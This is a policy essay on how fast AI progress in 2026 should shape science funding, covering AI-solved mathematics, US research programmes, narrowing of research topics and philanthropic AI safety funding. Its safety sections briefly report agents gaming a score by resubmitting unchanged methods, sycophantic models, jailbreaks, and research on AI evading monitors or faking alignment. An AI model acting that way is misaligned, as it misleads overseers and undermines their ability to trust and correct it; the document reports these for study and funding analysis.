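Britain's tests of hacking skill measured a danger, but a science funder may see fast progress as an opportunity. If AI is solving problems quickly in a field, grants there might achieve more than grants elsewhere. Mathematics is the best field for testing this idea, because AI made extraordinary progress there in 2026 and computers could check many of the results. The most prominent new money in the field goes to mathematicians who evaluate the theorems AI has already produced, rather than to producing more. Outside mathematics, AI tends to move fastest where data are plentiful, so funding its fastest fields could neglect topics with little data, which may need the money more.

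### Mathematics in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

An older estimate gives a sense of scale. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia to estimate that such problems have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that mathematicians settle half of any batch in a century. At that pace, the expected number of solutions in six months, out of 100 problems, is

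100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35.

The 2026 figure is about 90 times as high. The two lists of problems differ, and AI Impacts warned that biases probably distort its estimate. Still, the same formula predicts 21 solutions for the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is consistent with djbinder's finding that there were fewer than 32.

The count is a weaker guide to how AI would do on an ordinary problem. Mentions in papers measure how famous a problem is, and companies that want to impress people also choose famous problems. A release by OpenAI in October is more useful because it includes the number of attempts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 234, or 6% of the problems it attempted) and solved special cases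 of another 27%. Within days, OpenAI's repository listed 719 manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). A funder could therefore put the output at 234, 372 or 719, depending on whether it counted full solutions, problems with published results, or manuscripts.

Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release, the share was 21%. These figures don't support some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

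The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed both with computer checks described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

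### The mathematicians' declaration

By then, many leading mathematicians had objected to using such problems to measure progress. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had called in June for action on the challenges AI poses to mathematical research. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contained a sharper declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

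Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of understanding, because people could hardly ever do it without finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until it could go into a textbook. An AI system can now produce the solution without any person having the ideas. This is a case of Goodhart's law, although the measure had worked well for centuries. The medallists also pointed out that supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, so students can lose useful practice when AI solves those problems first.

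*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. It also includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding changes. For example, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though it fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expected groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

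Nguyen is right that mathematicians already trust work they have not read. But the classification of finite simple groups took decades, which gave its readers time to keep up, whereas OpenAI published 372 results in a day. Whether mathematicians can understand AI's proofs depends on how many people have time to study them, and that depends partly on funding.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the discovery and formal verification of the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". But it adds that the principles behind the prize concern both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding, and that the path to a rigorous human understanding will be arduous.

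### Why checkable answers make progress faster

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a formal proof. Besides making models easier to train, this makes them more useful afterwards. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

A model with a perfect checker can discard its failed attempts and return a correct proof, but otherwise somebody has to find the one or two good proofs among 200 plausible ones.

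The checker has to be very reliable. If it wrongly accepted 5% of bad proofs, it would accept about ten bad ones along with the two good ones, so five out of six accepted proofs would be wrong. Many fields have only checkers of this quality, or worse. A computer model can predict that a new drug will bind to a protein, but only trials show whether the drug helps patients. In practice, attempts are not independent, since a model may fail on some problems every time, but an accurate checker is still an advantage.

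Progress is also easier to measure when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows and columns in which every entry is +1 or −1. For any two different rows, multiplying the entries in matching columns and adding the products must give zero. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, too many to search. An ordinary computer can check a proposed grid in moments, because that takes only about 149 million multiplications.

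Automated checking doesn't show whether a solution matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the organisation relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort its problems into tiers of significance. Human judgement is also needed with Lean, which confirms that the steps of a proof are valid but not that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind.

How fast AI's measured progress is in a field also depends on how many suitable problems the field has. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from the huge number of problems Paul Erdős left behind. A field without such a list would look slower, even if AI could help there just as much.

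A list of open problems may stop being a useful measure of AI progress if people use it as a target. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field", because anyone can paste a published problem into a leading model and wait an hour or two for a proof. If mathematicians respond by keeping their best problems private, students will lose a source of ideas, and later counts of solved problems will cover a less and less representative selection.

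### Add money, withdraw it or move it

In October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are partners, that OpenAI is contributing $5 million, and that the effort will fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. Days later, the foundation invited applications for its *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026) from institutes that combine mathematics and AI, due 1 December.

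These funders reacted to AI progress and probably also to the row it caused. Euronews makes that connection in its headline, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). Two companies are also now helping to pay the people who will judge AI's work. Channelling the money through a foundation should reduce this conflict of interest, provided the foundation chooses the mathematicians and lets them publish unflattering conclusions.

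The best argument for more funding is that mathematical research has become more productive. If a mathematician with a good model can solve in a week a problem that once took a year, each grant buys more results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. However, AI companies already pay for much problem-solving, so under the marginal-value rule the argument supports giving university researchers access to good models more than a public programme to compete with the companies.

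The same facts can also be a reason to withdraw money. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. A council that pays somebody for three years to settle one conjecture now risks a company settling it in an afternoon. It would be sensible to stop making grants whose only product is an answer that a model can probably find.

Withdrawing funding from mathematics as a whole would be a much bigger mistake. It would take grants away from the people who can read the proofs, explain them and choose the next questions. The companies may also lose interest. The medallists complained that companies treat mathematics as a benchmark, and a company has less reason to pay for a benchmark once its models have done well on it and customers are no longer surprised.

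The remaining option is to move money within the field, to work AI does not yet do. A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. If OpenAI's failed attempts cost as much as its successes, the run of 4,000 problems cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each published result. If a mathematician needs three months to understand a result properly and explain it to others, and a year of a mathematician's time costs $200,000, each explanation costs $50,000, roughly 5 to 50 times as much as finding the result. Explaining all 372 would cost $18.6 million, more than the Simons partners' entire $15 million, some of which is in resources other than cash. Mathematicians would start with the most interesting results and might never reach the rest.

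Thirty-two mathematicians at a Harvard meeting in October reached similar conclusions without calculations. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), departments have for decades judged people mainly by the theorems they produce, and this no longer reflects the work the field needs. The participants wanted departments to give more credit for clear explanations, new questions, and turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics, and less for being first to prove a result, especially when anyone could get the proof from an AI tool with little work. They advised funders to put students and early-career mathematicians first.

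The participants were recommending more support for their own profession, so a funder should look for evidence beyond their word, such as the cost comparison. A harder objection is that AI may soon explain proofs as well as it finds them. Aaronson raises the possibility that people might be happy to leave understanding to AI models too. If explanation becomes cheap, the $50,000 in the calculation could fall to a few hundred dollars, and a ten-year programme of human explanation would look like a waste. Training would still have some value, because a society that relies on mathematics needs people who can judge AI output. But we don't know what AI will be able to do next, which is a good reason to keep grants for explanation short and to give students broad skills rather than train them for one task.

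### How the United States chooses fields

Mathematics is a small part of American science's shift towards AI. In July 2026, $5 billion was pledged for AI in government-backed research, even though total research funding was due to fall in 2027. If the AI money comes out of the same shrinking budget, funding for other research will fall faster than the total. Suppose a government spends 100 on research, including 5 on AI, and the next year spends 95, including 10 on AI. The total falls by 5%, but spending on everything else falls from 95 to 85, a cut of more than 10%.

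The government's main programme is the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy applies AI to science using the computers and data of its national laboratories. The executive order that launched it in November 2025 told the energy secretary to list at least 20 challenges of national importance that the secretary judged the mission could help with. The challenges had to come from areas such as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors.

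Officials therefore had to think about what AI could do, but the order did not call for them to use benchmark scores or growth rates. It started from what the country wanted, much as DARPA did when it chose Arabic and Chinese for its translation programme. Measured progress may have more influence later, because the order also provides for yearly updates to the list that take account of the mission's achievements.

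Mathematics is one of the fields where AI is advancing fastest, but it seems to have become a priority in the mission because of diplomacy rather than measured progress. *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (Hofer, 2026) quotes notes from a National Academies meeting where the astrophysicist David Spergel discussed Japan's part in the mission. According to the notes, Japan joined "on condition that AI for math be included as a priority area". This is a second-hand account of one remark, and it may not be accurate.

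Hofer, a mathematician, suspects that the Department of Energy thinks in terms of engineering goals, and that its officials may conclude that AI can do the mathematics without mathematicians. He admits that he is speculating. But if officials hear that AI has solved mathematics, they may consult mathematicians only after making the important decisions, including which problems AI should work on. Rapid AI progress in a field could therefore reduce that field's influence.

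The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, leaves more of the choice to scientists. Its reviewers judge each proposal on intellectual merit and broader impacts. Neither criterion covers how quickly AI is improving in the field, though a reviewer who has read about the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to ignore that progress. In 2024, two years before the rush of solved problems, the NSF opened a programme on AI, formal methods and mathematical reasoning. The programme therefore looks more like an early investment in a promising approach than a response to a trend.

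Progress data thus seem to have had little direct influence on which fields either body chose. This helps the Genesis Mission in one way, because a list based on national needs can include a field that has no benchmark. But AI may not be able to speed up work on an important problem much, and officials who never look at the evidence on progress could take years to find this out.

The choice of fields also concerns countries outside the United States. Seventeen countries have endorsed the Kyoto Vision, an international statement on AI in science. An endorsement is a sign of policy attention, but it requires little of a government. Finding out whether the 17 are shifting money toward the fields where AI moves fastest would require comparing how each divides its research budget before and after endorsing the statement.

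### More papers on fewer topics

A funder that pays for AI in science should also want to know how AI affects science as a whole. The best evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The papers covered physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, according to Physics World.

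There were too many papers for anyone to read, so Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI in their research. They compared these papers and their authors with the rest. They measured the range of topics by converting each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how widely a sample of points was spread. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* gives the main results.

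| Measure | Difference with AI use |
|---|---|
| Papers published per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received per scientist | 4.85 times as many |
| Time to become a research leader | 1.4 years shorter |
| Range of topics studied | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement between scientists | 22% lower |

Scientists who used AI wrote three times as many papers as those who didn't, and got about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. This gives ambitious young researchers a strong reason to use AI too. If many do, the field as a whole studies a narrower range of topics, and scientists build less on each other's work.

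The individual gains are probably not all due to AI. Scientists who adopt a new tool early may already be more productive, have larger teams or work at richer universities. To measure AI's effect, a funder would need to give randomly chosen applicants access to AI tools and compare them with the rest.

The model that identified AI papers also made mistakes. On papers that experts had labelled, its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged papers that were AI papers with the share of AI papers it found, was 0.875 out of 1. Even a model with a high score can wrongly flag many papers when AI papers are rare. For example, if 2% of all papers use AI, and the model finds 87.5% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others, then 36% of the papers it flags don't use AI. Random mistakes usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the true differences may be larger than the published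 ones. Mistakes that were more common in some subjects than in others could bias the results in either direction.

A 4.63% reduction in the range of topics is small, and some narrowing could be good if scientists are abandoning dead ends. The study also mostly covers years when "using AI" meant training a model on a particular dataset. The general-purpose agents of 2026 can read papers, write code and suggest experiments, so they may help in fields where earlier tools could not. They may also lead scientists to ask similar questions, since many use the same few models. The study can't show which effect is stronger.

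The direction of the finding still makes sense. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the same project, argues that incentives push scientists to optimise what they already know instead of making new discoveries. AI trained on existing data makes that optimisation much easier.

### When money follows progress

Funders who favor fields where AI is progressing quickly could make this narrowing worse. Suppose two diseases do equal harm. Hospitals have scans from a million patients with the first, but only a few thousand from patients with the second, because it mostly affects people in countries with few scanners. Researchers train AI to detect the first disease and create a benchmark for it, and scores rise. A funder that rewards rising scores pays for more work on the first disease, which produces yet more scans. The second disease has no benchmark, so measurements of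 AI progress don't show that work on it is lagging.

Both languages in DARPA's language programmes had scores, so a funder could adjust those scores for its own past spending, which it can't do in a field without data.

Scientists studying the second disease can see that colleagues with better data publish more and are promoted sooner, so some will switch even if their grants stay the same. If funders also move their grants, the people who might have collected the missing data will have left.

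One reply is that a funder should pay for data in the neglected fields so that AI can advance there too. The best example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. Public funders could support that work for decades because the structures were useful to biologists all along, whereas no company would have done so in the hope that somebody would eventually invent the right AI.

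The approach can also be expensive. The archive's American operators commonly assume that determining a structure again would cost about $100,000. At that price, replacing AlphaFold's training data would cost $17 billion, several times the July pledge for all AI in government-backed research. People also remember AlphaFold because it worked. Many other archives have never led to a comparable advance, so funders can't treat AlphaFold as the typical return on data.

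Data help most in fields held back by a lack of data. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth complains that funders and policymakers treat AI as a "magic accelerant" for science, and cites a comparison with adding lanes to a road when the delay is at the tollbooth. Suppose a medical project takes 10 months of data analysis and 50 months of clinical trials. If better data and AI made the analysis ten times as fast, the project would take 51 months instead of 60. A funder would do better to ask whether the trials could recruit patients faster. In mathematics, finding proofs was the slow part until 2026, but now the slow part may be reading them.

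A funder also has to ask who else would pay for a dataset. Companies have a strong motive to collect data on common diseases in rich countries, where they can sell the results. They have less reason to collect data on diseases that mainly affect poor people, on failed experiments, or on animals and soils that nobody sells. Funding a public dataset on one of these subjects is more likely to produce data that would not otherwise exist.

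Creating data can narrow a field if it is done badly. A large set of scans from one type of machine encourages researchers to study what that machine can detect. The goal of the University of Chicago project is AI that extends what scientists can sense and experiment on, and a funder could follow the same idea by paying for new kinds of measurement before more of the usual kind.

Before committing to a large dataset, a funder can test whether more data would help. It pays for a small sample, trains a model on half of it and then on all of it, and compares the error rates. Errors often fall by a fairly steady fraction each time the amount of data doubles. If each record costs £100, the error rate is 40% with 1,000 records, and doctors need it to be 10%, the funder can use that fraction to estimate how many more records it would need and what they would cost.

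| Error with 2,000 records | Records needed to reach 10% | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | About 15,000 | £1.5 million |
| 34% | About 370,000 | £37 million |

In either case the test costs £200,000. The research council with £50 million could easily afford the first dataset, but the second would take most of its budget for one disease. The forecast is rough because improvement may slow before the error rate reaches 10%, and two error rates measured on small samples could each be off by a few points. The council should therefore buy the records in stages and stop if the error rate stops falling as predicted. It would then be using progress data to decide whether a neglected field can catch up, rather than to pick fields that are already ahead.

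## Funding for AI safety research

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Funders of this research argue that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's knowledge of how to control them, and rapid AI progress has helped persuade them to spend more money and spend it sooner. That progress is much less useful for choosing between safety projects, and many benchmarks that researchers use to track safety mostly measure general ability.

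### The argument for backing the slower field

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general form of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies, and called this differential technological development. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the narrower term differential safety progress for technical work that improves an AI system's safety more than its other qualities.

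Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. One question it raises is whether training can improve the skills that mostly help defenders, such as detecting attacks, while barely improving those that mostly help attackers, such as evading detection.

Suppose AI will reach some dangerous ability in 60 months and researchers will have a reliable way to control it in 72, leaving a gap of 12 months. A grant that brings the control method forward by 6 months halves the gap. But if the same research also makes AI more capable and brings the dangerous ability forward by 2 months, the gap shrinks only to 8 months. If it brings the ability forward by 8 months, the gap grows to 14 months and the grant has done harm.

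Grants for AI safety research may end up funding capability research, and this is a realistic worry. Ren and colleagues list several arguments that particular kinds of safety research are capability research. People prefer clever assistants, for example, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences also tends to make it more capable. Methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check may help developers train still stronger systems. A defender of such research can reply that companies would have done it anyway, so a grant hardly changes when a dangerous ability arrives. Ren and colleagues distrust verbal arguments on both sides and prefer to rely on measurements.

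A lag in safety research also doesn't show that more money would shorten it. Safety research might be behind because it has had little funding, because the problems are extremely hard, or because the work takes time that money can't reduce. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest philanthropic funder, says in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) that fundamental research often takes years or even decades to produce usable techniques. Resolution, a new nonprofit laboratory, says that a shortage of experienced researchers to found teams already limits what funders can do.

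### Safety's share of papers and money

*The state of global AI safety research* (Emerging Technology Observatory, Georgetown University, 2024) estimates that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, based on an automated classifier that sorted papers by subject. The figure is old, and it depends on what the classifier counts as safety. For example, a paper on making image recognition more reliable might or might not be counted.

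For money, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds up philanthropic giving from public information. Its main entries show how rough the estimates are.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | In line with the funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Growth in its published total from January to June, doubled |
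| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from $130m granted so far and a plan to give $1bn to all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A job advertisement |
| SFF, funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $30m | Middle of an announced range of $20m to $40m |

With the smaller funders, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, including some money that one funder passes to another. The 2025 total is about 0.1% of that year's $581.7 billion in corporate AI investment. Safety's share of research spending is probably considerably higher, because the estimate leaves out AI companies' own safety teams and government bodies such as AISI, while the investment figure covers far more than research.

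Estimates of even a single funder's AI safety funding depend on which work is counted. Coefficient Giving puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only technical alignment and oversight projects, and put Coefficient Giving's total for the same year at about $12 million.

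A funder who looks only at safety's tiny share may miss how quickly its funding is growing. If the forecast is right, philanthropic spending has more than tripled in a year. If returns are also logarithmic, the next dollar does less than a third as much good as it did in 2025, unless the work has become more important or researchers can now achieve more with the money. Safety funders believe both have happened, but they have to argue for this separately, because the small share isn't evidence of either.

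### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Transformer's report on the launch quoted Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, as saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". OpenAI, which later contributed $7.5 million, gave much the same reason in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

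The fund supports research on designing AI systems that don't attempt harmful actions, and on stopping systems from succeeding if they do attempt them, which is called AI control. UK AISI organised its questions by academic discipline to attract people from outside the field. It also chose areas that it thinks the safety community underrates, which meant judging how crowded each area is within safety research.

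By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how UK AISI chose the first grantees. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sent proposals, which AISI assessed for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team strength. It invited 101 full applications and funded 60 projects, at an average of about £450,000 each if the whole fund went to them.

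The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model it will produce. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. No benchmark could have ranked these three projects, because they have no task in common and may take years to affect a real AI system.

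UK AISI had planned to open a second funding round in the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The £120 million AISI received in October could pay for some of these grants.

### Coefficient Giving

In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and set a higher bar for funding work in three.

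| Group | Areas | Favourites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Testing whether AI systems could get round the people and software that monitor them |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | Finding out when a model pretends to share its trainers' goals |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to predict or change what it does |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour |
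| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | New plans for aligning AI far more capable than people |

Open Philanthropy chose these areas because it wanted techniques that would keep AI agents safe once they could do most office work, and techniques that would still work on systems far beyond human ability. It also admitted that the list favoured areas its own evaluators knew, and did not claim that these were objectively the most important. Both areas in the last group faced the higher bar. That is understandable, because a proposal for an entirely new plan is hard to judge, but it steers applicants towards work that resembles what the field already does.

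The sums have since grown much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One reason is that many experts now expect AI to transform society sooner than they did, partly because its abilities have improved so quickly. Coefficient Giving also expects more donors to arrive, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well.

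Progress data therefore influenced how much Coefficient Giving spends and when. The choice of projects depends more on staff judgement. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements for trainee researchers, says that the technical safety team writes up possible grants in terms of importance, neglectedness and tractability. These criteria correspond closely to the terms of the marginal-value formula. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) also emphasises neglectedness, inviting founders to take on critical problems that "no one owns".

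Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant for a mathematicians' safety institute took 12 days from the first conversation. This speed makes sense if grants can make a difference for only a few more years. But faster approval will produce more mistakes, and a funder that can't easily measure results will be slow to notice them.

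Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant shows how hard it is to turn money into extra research. It went to Resolution, which Irving and several colleagues founded after leaving the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million comes at once and $52 million more depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is over four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and acknowledges that it may compete with other safety groups for recruits. If it hires 60 people, and 40 of them would have done similar work elsewhere, the grant adds 20 researchers, plus whatever the other 40 gain from working together with far more computing power.

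Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of AI safety funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two companies selling shares to the public. If so, safety funding would be most plentiful when investors were most excited about AI. A crash in AI shares could cut it sharply, even if the models already in use remained as dangerous as before.

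### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A funder would like to know which safety grants have worked, and Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks could show this. They ran principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. The combination captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a measure of each model's general ability.

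They then ranked the models by ability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

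| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises what is ethical | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers hard science questions, a task used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Avoids stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
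| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |

The ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks look much like additional ability tests. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A funder could mistakenly credit its grants with gains that would have happened without them.

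The negative results are more useful to a funder who accepts the argument for differential progress. Among these models, the more capable ones were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a funder had little reason to expect ordinary development to fix that problem.

These correlations come from 2024 models and are imprecise. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.4, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too. And researchers can still use a benchmark that tracks ability across models to test whether a safety method works, if they compare the same model with and without it.

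Ren and colleagues recommended reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with model ability. UK AISI has since made a stricter request in its research agenda, inviting researchers to create realistic alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse.

Funders can instead ask experts. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked approaches to AI safety and security by multiplying importance by tractability, and forecasting AI's capabilities came first. Six of the top ten involved better tests of dangerous abilities. But the ranking doesn't account for how crowded each approach already is, so it can't show where the next grant would do the most good.

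### AI agents as safety researchers

AI can now do much of the research on safety problems that have good benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

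The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that a method closed. For example, a method that raised the share of jailbreaks a model resisted from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, because the combined score was zero if any one result failed to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

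The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the gains carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to larger models. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one problem from a subset of seven. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors of about 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the result isn't a direct comparison. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

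Judging which research is worth doing seems harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, small differences between models mean little, but these results don't suggest that AI is getting better at the task. The human figure also shows that people often disagree about which proposal is better, so a perfect score may be impossible.

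### Why money may follow the scores

Suppose a funder makes 100 safety grants, half for problems with clear scores and half for problems without. When teams ask for renewal, those with clear scores can show a graph of rising scores, while the others may have only an argument. If the funder renews 90% of the grants with clear scores and 60% of the others each year, then after three years 77% of the remaining grants will be for problems with clear scores, even if the funder never decided that those problems matter more.

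AI agents could strengthen this drift because they produce graphs that show progress so cheaply. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding chips. Under the marginal-value rule, this may be a reason to fund less of this work, since a problem that anyone can work on for a few thousand dollars hardly needs a large grant, although a funder could take it as a reason to fund much more. Chen and colleagues also warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to improve.

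In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, AISI researchers Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that people working on AI's abilities can usually measure the results they want, while alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence because they can't safely put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves. They also list dividing resources between research directions as one of the important tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

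They also warn that evidence can look stronger than it is. If three independent studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If they all share a mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. AI agents built on one model may well share assumptions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. A funder would learn more from a few studies with different methods than from hundreds of similar ones.

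Resolution criticises AI companies' safety teams for settling on too few approaches, but it too prefers work that can be checked. It favours theory partly because proofs help to filter out false progress by AI agents, much as they do in mathematics. But a proof about a simplified system may not apply to a real one, and Resolution accepts that it will still need experiments and human judgement about which theorems are worth proving.

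*Open Problems in AI Evaluation*, published by the International Programme on AI Evaluation in December 2026, proposes that people keep control of what research is done on testing AI. Researchers increasingly use AI to do this testing, and the paper warns that the field could neglect "problems that AI cannot see" and give too much weight to those that are obvious to AI. Human experts drew up a list of 39 open problems, including models that notice when they are being tested and rare events that tests miss. On a public platform, researchers and others can propose questions, set priorities and track who is working on what. The programme also hopes to measure how much AI already influences the choice of research.

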